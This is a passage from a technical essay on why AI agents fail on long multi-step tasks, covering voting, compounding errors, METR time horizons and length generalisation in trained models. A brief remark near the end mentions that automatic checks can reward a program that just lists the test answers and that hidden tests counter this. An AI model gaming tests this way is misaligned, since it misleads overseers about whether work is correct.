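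While the old count and the delivery note are still in the context window, the model might notice that they don't add up to 424. Once the software clears the window, it can't, unless it has something to compare the number with, such as a list of all deliveries or a fresh count of the shelves. (A stale note differs in that it was right when the agent wrote it.)

If a check of this kind finds and repairs 99% of mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the run can be a hundred times as long with the same chance of failure. But a check with a fixed success rate only extends the run by a fixed factor, so a long enough run will still probably fail.

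### Voting on each step

Another way to repair mistakes is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. With three votes and *e* = 0.001, the majority is wrong only if at least two votes are wrong, and the probability of that is about 3*e*², or 3 in a million. The length of run that succeeds half the time increases from 693 steps to about 230,000.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a more economical rule, which keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other. The race between the right and wrong answers is then a classic gambling problem, and the wrong answer wins with probability

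1 / (1 + ((1 − *e*)/*e*)^*k*).

For small *e*, this is close to *e*^*k*. The table shows how many steps a run can have and still succeed half the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 693 | 7 |
| 2 | 690,000 | 56 |
| 3 | 690 million | 510 |
| 7 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 million |

The number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of the run's length, so no fixed number is enough for every run. If all *n* votes at a step are wrong in the same way, which happens with probability *e*^*n*, no method of counting them can recover the right answer. An even chance of success over *T* steps therefore requires *e*^*n* to be at most 0.69/*T*, so *n* must be at least ln(*T*/0.69) / ln(1/*e*).

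This growth is slow. Going from a million steps to a trillion only about doubles the votes per step. The software can also handle a run whose length isn't set in advance, by raising the required lead as the run goes on. If it keeps the chance of a mistake at step *t* below 0.1/*t*², these chances add up to less than 0.17, so even an endless run has at least an 83% chance of containing no mistake.

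### When mistakes coincide

These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong vote doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that the model is right 99.9% of the time on most steps, but that on one step in 10,000, misleading wording makes it give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A million-step run contains about a hundred such steps. Voting makes errors on these steps more likely, because each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding votes increases the chance that the wrong answer wins.

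With deterministic decoding, a thousand votes on the same prompt are identical, so they contain no more information than one. This is harmless in Schuurmans's system because its 29 prompts were checked. An agent encounters prompts that nobody has checked, so its votes need some randomness or variation in wording.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Much of the argument about long runs concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the rule for choosing the next move stays the same.

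Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models usually solved puzzles with up to five or six disks. Their accuracy began to collapse at seven and eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and they failed completely on larger puzzles. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models also wrote much less on puzzles they couldn't solve. Many readers took these failures as evidence that the models couldn't really reason.

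A small, constant error rate would also produce a sharp drop. With a 1% chance of error on each move, the chance of a perfect solution would be 73% for five disks, 53% for six, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. But no single rate fits the results exactly. The first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves with eight disks, but after as many as 100 with ten.

One of the critics' two main objections was that the models ran out of room to write the answer. At ten tokens per move, a full solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, more than most models of the time could output. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the collapse began well within the models' output limits, and they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the experiment. Their reply seems right for seven and eight disks, where the first mistake came long before the model could have run out of room.

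The other objection was that listing moves is a poor test of reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several of the same models wrote a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The models therefore had a correct method but lost track of the puzzle when they listed the moves themselves. The test is weaker evidence of whether they could have discovered the method, because the program is a textbook exercise that they had surely seen in training.

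*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* adds that some of the original experiments used puzzles with no solution. This is a serious flaw in the River Crossing tests, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi tests, because every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out its thinking first, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

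Before the full run, they measured error rates on random steps and used the formula to choose a lead of three votes. With about one mistake per thousand answers, a lead of two would have given the run only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding, while a lead of three would almost always be enough if errors were independent.

The software discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, to make errors less likely to coincide. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model had got stuck in a loop. When the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong rose well above the number expected if errors were independent.

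The finished run contained no mistakes. Voting settled nearly every step within the first few rounds, but one step took 18 rounds for no obvious reason. A few more steps like that could have ruined the run, so its success depended partly on the puzzle being uniform.

The run needed very little memory, because recording which of three pegs each of the 20 disks is on takes only 32 bits. Keeping the position outside the model let every call start from a position already chosen by vote, with none of the earlier text. Voting on whole solutions would not have worked, because at one mistake per thousand moves, almost no two attempts at a million moves would be identical. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

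A drawback of splitting the task this finely is that a model given only the current position can't tell whether an earlier move was wrong, so a mistake that wins the vote goes uncorrected. *LEAD* (2026), which tests single-step calls on the Tower of Hanoi and the puzzle Checkers Jumping, names this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle faster. They wanted to test whether a model can follow a given plan for a very long time. It can, if someone has already broken the plan into small steps that each have one correct answer. Most office or research work is harder to divide, and two good answers may be worded differently, so the software would need a way to recognise that they agree. Meyerson and colleagues leave this to future work, apart from a first attempt at multiplying large numbers.

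### Errors that breed errors

The formula also assumes that *e* stays constant throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with simple addition. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The plan and the list were both in the model's context window, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan.

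All but the smallest models in this experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to a wrong previous total.

Part of the decline could have come from the growing length of the text. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no wrong answers in the history, the largest models were almost perfect, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of long text but not the effect of the model's own mistakes. Earlier mistakes probably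 lead to more mistakes because the models learned to continue text in the same style, and a history full of wrong sums is most naturally followed by another wrong sum.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that think before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. An agent whose context window has been cleared may not be able to disregard its earlier answers in this way, because the total in its file may be all that is left of the earlier work.

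Models that don't think first did considerably better when shown only the most recent turns, because they saw fewer old mistakes. Asking the model to check its previous total gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and also contained mistakes. Majority voting helped only slightly, which seems to conflict with the Hanoi result. The results may differ because Sinha and colleagues' votes all came from a model reading the same flawed history, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a clean position.

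Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every mistake is fatal, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Newer models can still lose accuracy over a chain of harder steps. GPT-6 Astra failed three of 70 chains of maths problems from Zhao and colleagues, with the full history in its context window, which is about one fatal mistake in 370 problems. That test didn't plant wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether Astra's mistakes led to more mistakes.

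To see whether the effect occurs in practice, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. These figures rely on judgements about messy records, so they are much weaker evidence than the results on the sums.

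### What METR's time horizons measure

At one mistake per thousand steps, an agent would rarely finish a job of several thousand steps, yet current agents complete some very long tasks. METR, a research non-profit, measures this with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

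The length of a task means human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measured it for its earlier set of 228 software tasks. Several engineers, typically about four, attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's value. It then ran each model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling choices, the chance of success on a task of human length *t* is

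1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. How long the model takes doesn't enter the calculation. METR (2026) warns in another note that a horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own.

A horizon can't be converted directly into an error rate per step. If a 24-hour task took an agent 1,000 tool calls and every mistake were fatal, an even chance of success would mean an error rate of 0.07% per call. With 10,000 calls, it would be 0.007%. But many mistakes in software work aren't fatal, because the agent runs the program, sees that it fails and tries again. Its rate of uncorrected mistakes may be far lower than its overall rate.

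The results also do not fit a constant chance of failure per hour of human working time. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. If the failure rate were constant, a model that succeeded on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate for AI agents as a simple starting assumption. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a curve in which the failure rate could rise or fall with task length. The rate fell for every model, and it fell faster for humans.

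Hamilton interprets this falling failure rate as models improving during a run, which would contradict Sinha and colleagues. But METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the curve compares short tasks with long ones. The rate can fall because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model fails at a constant 10% per hour on half of all tasks and 1% per hour on the other half. It will complete 31% of 50-hour tasks, but its average first-hour failure rate of 5.5% would predict only 6%. The difficult tasks cause most of the early failures, and almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Hamilton also notes that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

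The choice of curve matters most to someone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 21 minutes. With Hamilton's curve and the typical shape that Ord quotes for earlier models, the same model would reach 99% only on tasks of little more than a minute. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, yet Ord reports that its estimate of the 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Nobody has run enough easy tasks to tell which is right.

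The 50% horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The continued gains are on tasks whose answers a program can check. The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on them. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. An agent doing such work can't run a test to expose a mistake, so the mistake can stay in its files until a person reads them.

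## Why training on answers or rewards may miss the general method

Voting and checking can repair occasional slips, but they help much less if a model has learned a method that fails beyond a certain length, because most of its votes will then be wrong. The universality proofs don't rule this out, because they concern expressivity, which is what a model can compute with some setting of its weights. Whether the model learns a general method depends on which setting training finds from a given amount of data and computation.

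### The argument from finite data

The case for doubting that training finds general methods has four steps:

1. Training data are finite, so there is a longest example.
2. Many methods give the right answer on every example. Some of them work at any length, and others only up to the longest example.
3. All of these methods get the same training score, so the score can't determine which one the model learns.
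4. The outcome therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it settle on one method over another that fits equally well. This comes from the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure, and it may not favour the general method.

Suppose a model trains on sums of numbers with up to five digits. The method children learn at school adds one column at a time from the right, carrying a 1 when necessary, until there are no digits left. A second method does the same but always stops after five columns and writes down any final carry. A third looks up the answer in a table of all 10 billion pairs of numbers below 100,000. All three get every training example right. For 300,000 + 400,000, the second method gives 0 and the third has no entry.

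Real models have failed in this way. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit additions and then couldn't add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit additions did carry over to 60-digit ones. Longer examples helped where a larger model hadn't, and beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

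The four steps show only that training can miss the general method. A learner with the right bias would still find it, and the obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity.

### Choosing the simplest program that fits

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study a learner that tries programs from simplest to most complex and returns the first one that fits the examples. They prove that no other learner can guarantee the right program from shorter examples. In the addition example, this learner would reject the table because it is enormous. It would probably also reject the method that stops after five columns, since the instruction to stop makes the program slightly longer.

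The required length of the examples depends on the kind of program. For a finite-state machine with *n* states, seeing every string of up to 2*n* − 2 symbols is enough. The two-state machine that reports whether a string has an odd number of ones needs only the strings of up to two bits. A machine with 100 states may need strings of 198 bits, and there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ strings of up to that length. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets, Chen and colleagues prove that no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar.

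Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the same for an idealised transformer with only two layers. If someone could calculate a sufficient length, they could also tell whether two programs agree on all inputs, by comparing them on every string up to that length. But some of these programs accept a string only if the numbers of different letters in it solve a particular equation in whole numbers. Such a program differs from one that always answers "no" exactly when the equation has a solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

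With fixed-precision numbers, which real chips use, a sufficient example length does exist, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program. These are worst cases, and many useful programs need much shorter examples. The proofs also assume that the learner is given an upper limit on the program's complexity. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner without this information still reaches the right program eventually, but cannot determine when it has done so.

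Going through every program would take far too long in any case. Levin's search, which Li and Wang's transformer could simulate, gives each program a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of length. It therefore takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps to finish running an *l*-bit program that needs *t* steps. A 100-bit program (about 12 typed characters) that needs 1,000 steps would take around 10³³ steps to finish. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 million years.

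### Tests and time limits

Passing a finite set of tests can't prove that a program is correct on all inputs, because some other program gives the same answers up to the length of the longest test and different ones beyond it. Schuurmans's 29 checks could cover every possible tape only because the run was already divided into steps that depend only on the current state and symbol. A trained network's computation usually isn't divided this way.

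Training also needs a limit on how long the system runs. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, report that letting their system run without a limit was unstable and computationally infeasible, so they set a maximum number of steps and forced the system to produce output when few steps remained.

Such a limit penalises general methods that take many steps. Comparing two *n*-bit strings on Zubić and colleagues' tape, for example, takes about 2*n*² commands, so with a limit of 1,000 commands the method can finish only if the strings have at most 22 bits. On longer strings it earns no reward, whereas a controller that guesses immediately is right half the time if half the pairs match, so adding longer examples to the training data would reward guessing.

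### Why tool calls are hard to learn from results

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training software calculates how a tiny change would affect the error, then adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error. This works only if small changes in the weights cause small changes in the result. A controller that switches from reading cell 5 to reading cell 6 gets a different symbol, and there is no cell in between. Zaremba and Sutskever point out that gradients can't pass through databases and search engines for the same reason.

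Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by trying commands out. The software samples commands from the model's current probabilities, scores the finished run, and makes the commands in high-scoring runs more likely. This works with any kind of store, because the software needs only the commands and the final score.

But high scores may be extremely rare. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls, the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of success is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Many training methods compare each run's score with the average score of a group of runs on the same problem. If every run fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing.

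Even when scores vary, a single score for the whole run doesn't show which calls were responsible. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If 199 calls are right and the last one is wrong, training makes all 200 less likely. The right calls do better on average, but the difference can take a great many runs to show.

Training on short tasks before longer ones, an approach called a curriculum, makes rewards common enough to learn from. A model that gets each call right 90% of the time completes a 10-call task in 35% of attempts. If practice on short tasks raises its accuracy to 99% per call, it will complete 13% of 200-call tasks. However, the longest task in the curriculum still has a finite length.

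### Shortcuts

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential operations before it produces a token. Following a finite-state machine through 100 symbols normally takes 100 sequential operations. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that shallow transformers learn to reach the final state in fewer steps by processing the symbols in parallel.

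To tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, for instance, a transformer could count all the ones at once and check whether the total is odd. This would work at any length if the network could classify every total correctly. But in random strings of 100 bits, the total is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network could do very well in training without learning to classify a total of 90.

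In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the test strings came from a different distribution from the training strings. The transformer learned the step-by-step method instead when it had to write down the state after every symbol and its attention was biased towards recent tokens. This method stayed accurate on the new strings but was slower than the shortcut.

Models can also use their own memory as a shortcut. Houliston and colleagues gave small transformers a working lookup tool, but the models mostly memorised the database when it held fewer than about 1,000 facts.

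### Neural Turing Machines

One way to train a network with an external memory is to make the memory continuous. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a controller to a memory with 128 rows of 20 numbers. The controller reads the memory much as attention reads a context window, by taking a weighted average of all the rows. To write, it partly erases each row and adds new numbers, both in proportion to the row's weight. The paper calls these operations "blurry". A small change in these weights causes a small change in what the controller reads, so gradient descent can train the whole system.

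The controller can find rows by the similarity of their contents, or move a short distance from the rows it used last. Blurry movement gradually spreads the focus from one row to its neighbours, so the controller also has an operation that sharpens the focus.

Graves and colleagues trained the system to copy random sequences of up to 20 items. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 items with very few mistakes. With 120 items, it wrote one item twice, which put everything after it one place late. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network without external memory, quickly got worse beyond 20. The memory traces suggested that gradient descent had taught the controller something close to the general method from short examples: write each item in the next row, go back to the start, and read the rows in order.

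In another experiment, the system could do only part of the task beyond its training range. It had to copy a sequence a given number of times, up to ten in training, and then signal that it had finished. With more repeats, it kept copying fairly accurately but lost count, and it gave the signal after every copy beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues think this happened because they gave the system the number of repeats as the size of a single input, which doesn't extend easily beyond the training range.

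A blurry memory also takes a lot of computation, because every read and write involves every row. That is manageable with 128 rows but not with a billion. *To Infinity and Beyond* notes that these machines never came into wide use. They could also be difficult to train. *A Stable Neural Turing Machine (NTM) Implementation* (2018) lists seven public versions and reports that some failed in training when their gradients turned into invalid numbers, while others learned slowly. Later designs used stacks and queues, or kept track of which rows were free so that developers could enlarge the memory after training.

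### Learning to use discrete tapes

Zaremba and Sutskever's system used a discrete tape and combined both kinds of training. The controller learned where to move through reinforcement learning and what to write through gradient descent. The tasks were to copy, reverse or repeat a sequence, or to remove duplicate symbols. Without a curriculum, the system solved only the shortest sequences, of about five symbols.

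With a curriculum, an LSTM controller learned two of the five tasks. A second controller learned all five, but it had a built-in route for copying symbols directly between the tapes, which was of little use for tasks other than rearranging symbols. The system did not learn long addition or a general method for sorting. It sorted reasonably well, but with an improvised method that relied heavily on the controller's own memory. Although the system is Turing complete in principle, Zaremba and Sutskever describe it as "not very powerful because it is very difficult to train".

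*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) gives a clear example of a method tied to the training length. To reverse a string, the controller has to move right until it reaches an end marker, then move left and copy each symbol. After training on strings of up to 10 symbols, controllers with their own memory had learned that the turn always comes within 10 steps. On longer strings, their choice of direction became uncertain. This happened even when the researchers supplied the correct moves during training, so the cause wasn't the difficulty of finding those moves by trial and error.

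A controller with no memory of its own couldn't count its steps, so it had to rely on the marker. Its method worked on much longer strings. The table shows how many of ten reinforcement-learning runs succeeded with the improved training method, which included a curriculum.

| Task | 100 digits or symbols | 1,000 digits or symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing, controller with memory | 0% | 0% |
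| Reversing, controller without memory | 90% | 90% |
| Adding two numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Adding three numbers, with extra curriculum | 80% | 60% |
| Multiplying by a single digit | 100% | 0% |

A model can pass a finite test without learning the general method. In multiplication, every run passed at 100 digits and none passed at 1,000. Larger controllers also tended to do worse. With ordinary training, 90% of runs learned to copy with a 200-unit controller, but only 30% did with a 600-unit one. Limiting the controller's memory removes some methods that work only on short examples, but it also rules out tasks like addition, where the controller has to remember a carry.

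### Which memories help a network generalise

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues compared memory structures on a much larger scale. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory they need: a fixed number of states, a stack or a tape. The researchers trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best network of each kind got right. Guessing would score 50%.

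| Task | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Writing a string twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

The recurrent networks mostly follow the hierarchy. A stack is enough to reverse a string but not to write it twice in the original order, while a tape is enough for both. The right memory structure seems to have made the general method much easier to find from short examples.

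Multiplication has a separate explanation. Even perfect training couldn't have taught these networks the usual method, because it takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n*-digit numbers and the networks could take only a fixed number of steps per symbol.

The transformers could fit the training examples but failed on longer inputs, for yet another reason. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the encodings that mark each token's position took on values that hadn't occurred in training. The activations for inputs of 150 symbols were very different from those for 40. More training data didn't solve the problem.

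These scores are the best of at least ten attempts, so they don't show what training usually finds. The transformers also had to answer without writing any intermediate steps, unlike today's reasoning models. *To Infinity and Beyond* lists later work that used better position encodings, different output formats and written-out steps to improve transformers' results on long inputs. Its own models went from five-digit to 1,000-digit addition after training on records of every correct tool call.

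Researchers now predict that a transformer will generalise well on tasks that have short programs in RASP, a language built from operations that transformers can carry out. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues report that others have proved a version of this prediction for an idealised training procedure. A task's place in the Chomsky hierarchy therefore matters less for transformers than how simply the task can be expressed in those operations.

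### A language model that learns to take notes

Today's language models start reinforcement learning with a great advantage over the controllers of 2015, because they can already read, summarise and follow instructions. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used these abilities to train models with 7 and 14 billion weights to answer questions about documents far longer than their window of about 8,000 tokens. The model reads the document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step, it sees the question, one chunk and its notes of up to 1,024 tokens, then rewrites the notes. After the last chunk, it answers from the notes alone.

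Training rewards only a correct final answer and gives every step of a run the same credit. The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long (12 chunks), while the longest test documents had 3.5 million tokens (700 chunks). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with an ordinary model with a million-token window for comparison.

| Document length (tokens) | MemAgent, 14 billion weights | Qwen2.5-14B-1M |
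|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
| 56,000 | 83.6 | 57.0 |
| 448,000 | 79.7 | 8.6 |
| 896,000 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| 3.5 million | 71.1 | – |

Newer models use long context windows far better than Qwen2.5 did, so MemAgent's slow decline is more informative than the gap between the columns. MemAgent's score fell by about nine points between 2 chunks and 700. If the whole drop came from losing information while rewriting the notes, roughly one rewrite in 5,600 caused a wrong answer that would otherwise have been right. The same system without reinforcement learning declined substantially as documents got longer, so the training clearly helped.

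Several features of the task probably explain why the method carried over to longer documents. Most chunks contain nothing relevant, so the model should usually leave its notes unchanged, and many imperfect rewrites do no harm. The model also succeeds often enough from the start to earn rewards. Unless it writes a count in its notes, nothing indicates whether it is on chunk 3 or chunk 300. A method that works only for the first 12 chunks would therefore be harder to learn than one that works for any number, as with the memoryless controller that reversed strings.

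MemAgent's notes, however, have a fixed maximum length and each version replaces the last, so the system is finite-state and doesn't show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use an unbounded store. MemAgent is also given the question before it starts reading. The web agents in *AMBER* rewrote their memory in the same way but didn't know what they would need later, and they soon lost information they needed.

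### Writing the method as a program

A model with a code interpreter can write down a general method and have the interpreter carry it out. For addition, it can write `a + b`, and Python will add numbers of any length that fits in memory. The forum post *LLMs and computation complexity* gives the harder example of applying the scrambling function SHA-1 to a short text 500 times. The post points out that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so it can't do all 500 rounds before writing its answer. But it can write a loop of a few lines to do them, and 5 million rounds would require changing only one number in the program.

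This avoids much of the finite-data argument. In a programming language, the general version of a method is often shorter than one that stops at a certain length, so a model that writes ordinary code will tend to produce the general version. The proofs about learning from examples also don't apply to a learner that can read the rule. Besides answers, models have trained on textbooks and public code, which state rules such as "repeat for every column" that exclude stopping after five columns.

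The forum post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* argues that a model that stores a separate solution for every task has to grow with the number and complexity of the tasks, while a model that works out solutions as it goes can stay the same size if it has enough computation time or external memory.

In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, models that lost track when listing the moves could still write code for a known method, and then the length of the solution no longer mattered.

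Writing code works less well when each step requires judgement. On OOLONG, where the model had to sort questions into categories, GPT-5 did best when its code could call a language model for each piece of the input. The loop is general, but the result still depends on the model's accuracy on each piece.

It also matters whether software can check the result, and METR's November update found that models do worse on tasks where it can't. Automatic checks can also reward the wrong method, because a program that simply lists the test answers would pass every test. Hiding some tests, especially long ones, makes it much harder to pass this way.

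### Methods that nobody has written down

The finite-data argument is stronger when the training data contain no general method for the task. The model then has to find one, and rewards on short cases don't determine which method it finds. Training on answers alone can still lead to memorising, as it did with Wikum and colleagues' query encoders.

But a model can still find a method that is absent from its training data. Willison (2025) observes that a model using tools in a loop can solve a problem by brute force, if someone can set up the right tools and define what counts as success. This resembles Levin's search, but with programs tried in a much better order. Levin's search gives a particular 100-bit program about 1 in 10³⁰ of its running time, however sensible the program is. A trained model concentrates on plausible combinations of familiar parts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000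 chance of producing the right program, the model will need about 10,000 attempts on average, which software can run and check automatically.

How well this works for a new problem depends on the probability the model assigns to the right program, and no theorem gives a useful lower bound on that probability. It depends just as much on how candidate programs are checked. Lewandowski and colleagues' automated search for a prompt could test every case because the universal system had a finite list of rules. Most new methods have no such list, and several candidate programs may pass every short test but give different outputs on longer inputs.

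Running the candidate programs on longer inputs can expose the disagreement, and a slow but trustworthy method can sometimes show which is right. A proof by induction can cover inputs of every length, and other software can check the proof, but someone still has to state correctly what the program is supposed to do.

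## What training on written-out tool calls achieves

A model trained only on answers has to infer the method, and several methods may fit. A trajectory, the full record of a run, narrows the possibilities because it shows every command, every reply and the reasoning in between. *To Infinity and Beyond*, an ICLR 2026 paper from Apple, proves that some models need repeated tool calls, and that a simple learner can learn general methods from trajectories that contain such calls. The results apply to any model with a fixed number of internal states, including state-space models such as Mamba, recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and transformers whose attention reaches back only a fixed distance.

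### Why a single tool call is not enough

Suppose a model has 1,000 internal states and must repeat a string of random digits. When it starts to answer, it is in one of those states, and its answer depends only on that state, so it can give at most 1,000 different answers. There are 100,000 equally likely five-digit strings, so it will be right at most 1% of the time. With six digits, the limit is 0.1%.

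The theorem in *To Infinity and Beyond* extends this argument to every task where the number of likely answers keeps growing, such as long addition or sorting. If the smallest set of answers that covers a share α of cases contains more answers than the model has states, the model gets at least 1 − α of the cases wrong. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't help, because the reasoning passes through the same states. Randomness doesn't help either, since the model would do at least as well by always giving the most likely answer for its state.

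To solve the problem, the model needs repeated tool calls, which let it fetch the answer from a store one digit at a time. With a single call, a calculator could return the exact sum of two enormous numbers, but the model would then have to copy the sum into its answer from its own memory. A developer could send the calculator's result straight to the user, but the theorem covers only what the model writes.

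### A learner that fills in a table

In the positive result, the model gets a tape that already holds the input, and it can issue any number of commands to read, write and move. Zubić and colleagues proved that some controller can carry out any computation with such a tape. The question here is whether a learner can find the right controller from examples.

The training examples are trajectories of a Turing machine that solves the task. Each step records the machine's current state, its commands to read, write and move, and the tool's reply. After the machine halts, the trajectory continues with one read command for each symbol of the answer, moving along the tape.

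The learner makes a table of every pair of state and symbol in the trajectories and what came next. On a new problem, it looks up the current pair and repeats what followed, or stops if the pair isn't in the table. This method uses string matching, not gradient descent. The researchers expect a similar result for gradient descent on a simple recurrent network, but they haven't proved it.

A machine's *M* pairs stay the same however long the input is, so a learner that has seen them all is right at every length. A learner that is allowed to fail on a share ε of inputs can miss pairs that rarely occur. The proof uses *M* ln(*M*/δ)/ε examples of each length up to some length *n*₀, where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. For a machine the size of U(15,2), which has 30 pairs, setting ε and δ to 1% gives about 24,000 examples per length. Far fewer would probably be enough, because one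 run usually visits many pairs.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable *n*₀ exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. If the machine has a rule used only on inputs longer than 1,000 symbols, trajectories from shorter inputs will never contain that rule. The finite-data argument therefore still applies to any step missing from the trajectories. It doesn't apply to the steps they contain, because the learner assumes from the outset that the state and symbol determine what comes next.

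### Adding two numbers with pointers

The experiments on arithmetic used a slightly different tool. It stores the problem and whatever the model writes, apart from commands and replies. The model reads this text through pointers that move one place at a time, and can't overwrite any of it. To add 58 and 27, the model does the following:

1. It moves one pointer right to the plus sign and the other to the equals sign, then moves each back to the last digit of its number.
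2. It reads 8 and 7, writes 5 and a carry of 1, and moves both pointers left.
3. It reads 5 and 2, adds the carry, writes 8 and a carry of 0, and moves both pointers left again.
4. Neither pointer is on a digit now, so it writes a marker for the start of the answer.
5. The sum is in memory backwards, so it moves a pointer to the marker and then left, skipping the carries and copying out 8 and 5.

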